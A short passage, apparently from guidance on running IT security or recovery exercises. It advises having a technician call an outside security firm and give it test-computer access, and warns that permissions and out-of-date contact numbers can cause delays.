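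The technician should also phone the outside security firm during the exercise and let its staff log in to a test computer. Arranging permission and login details can take longer than the repair, and the phone number on the printed list may be wrong.
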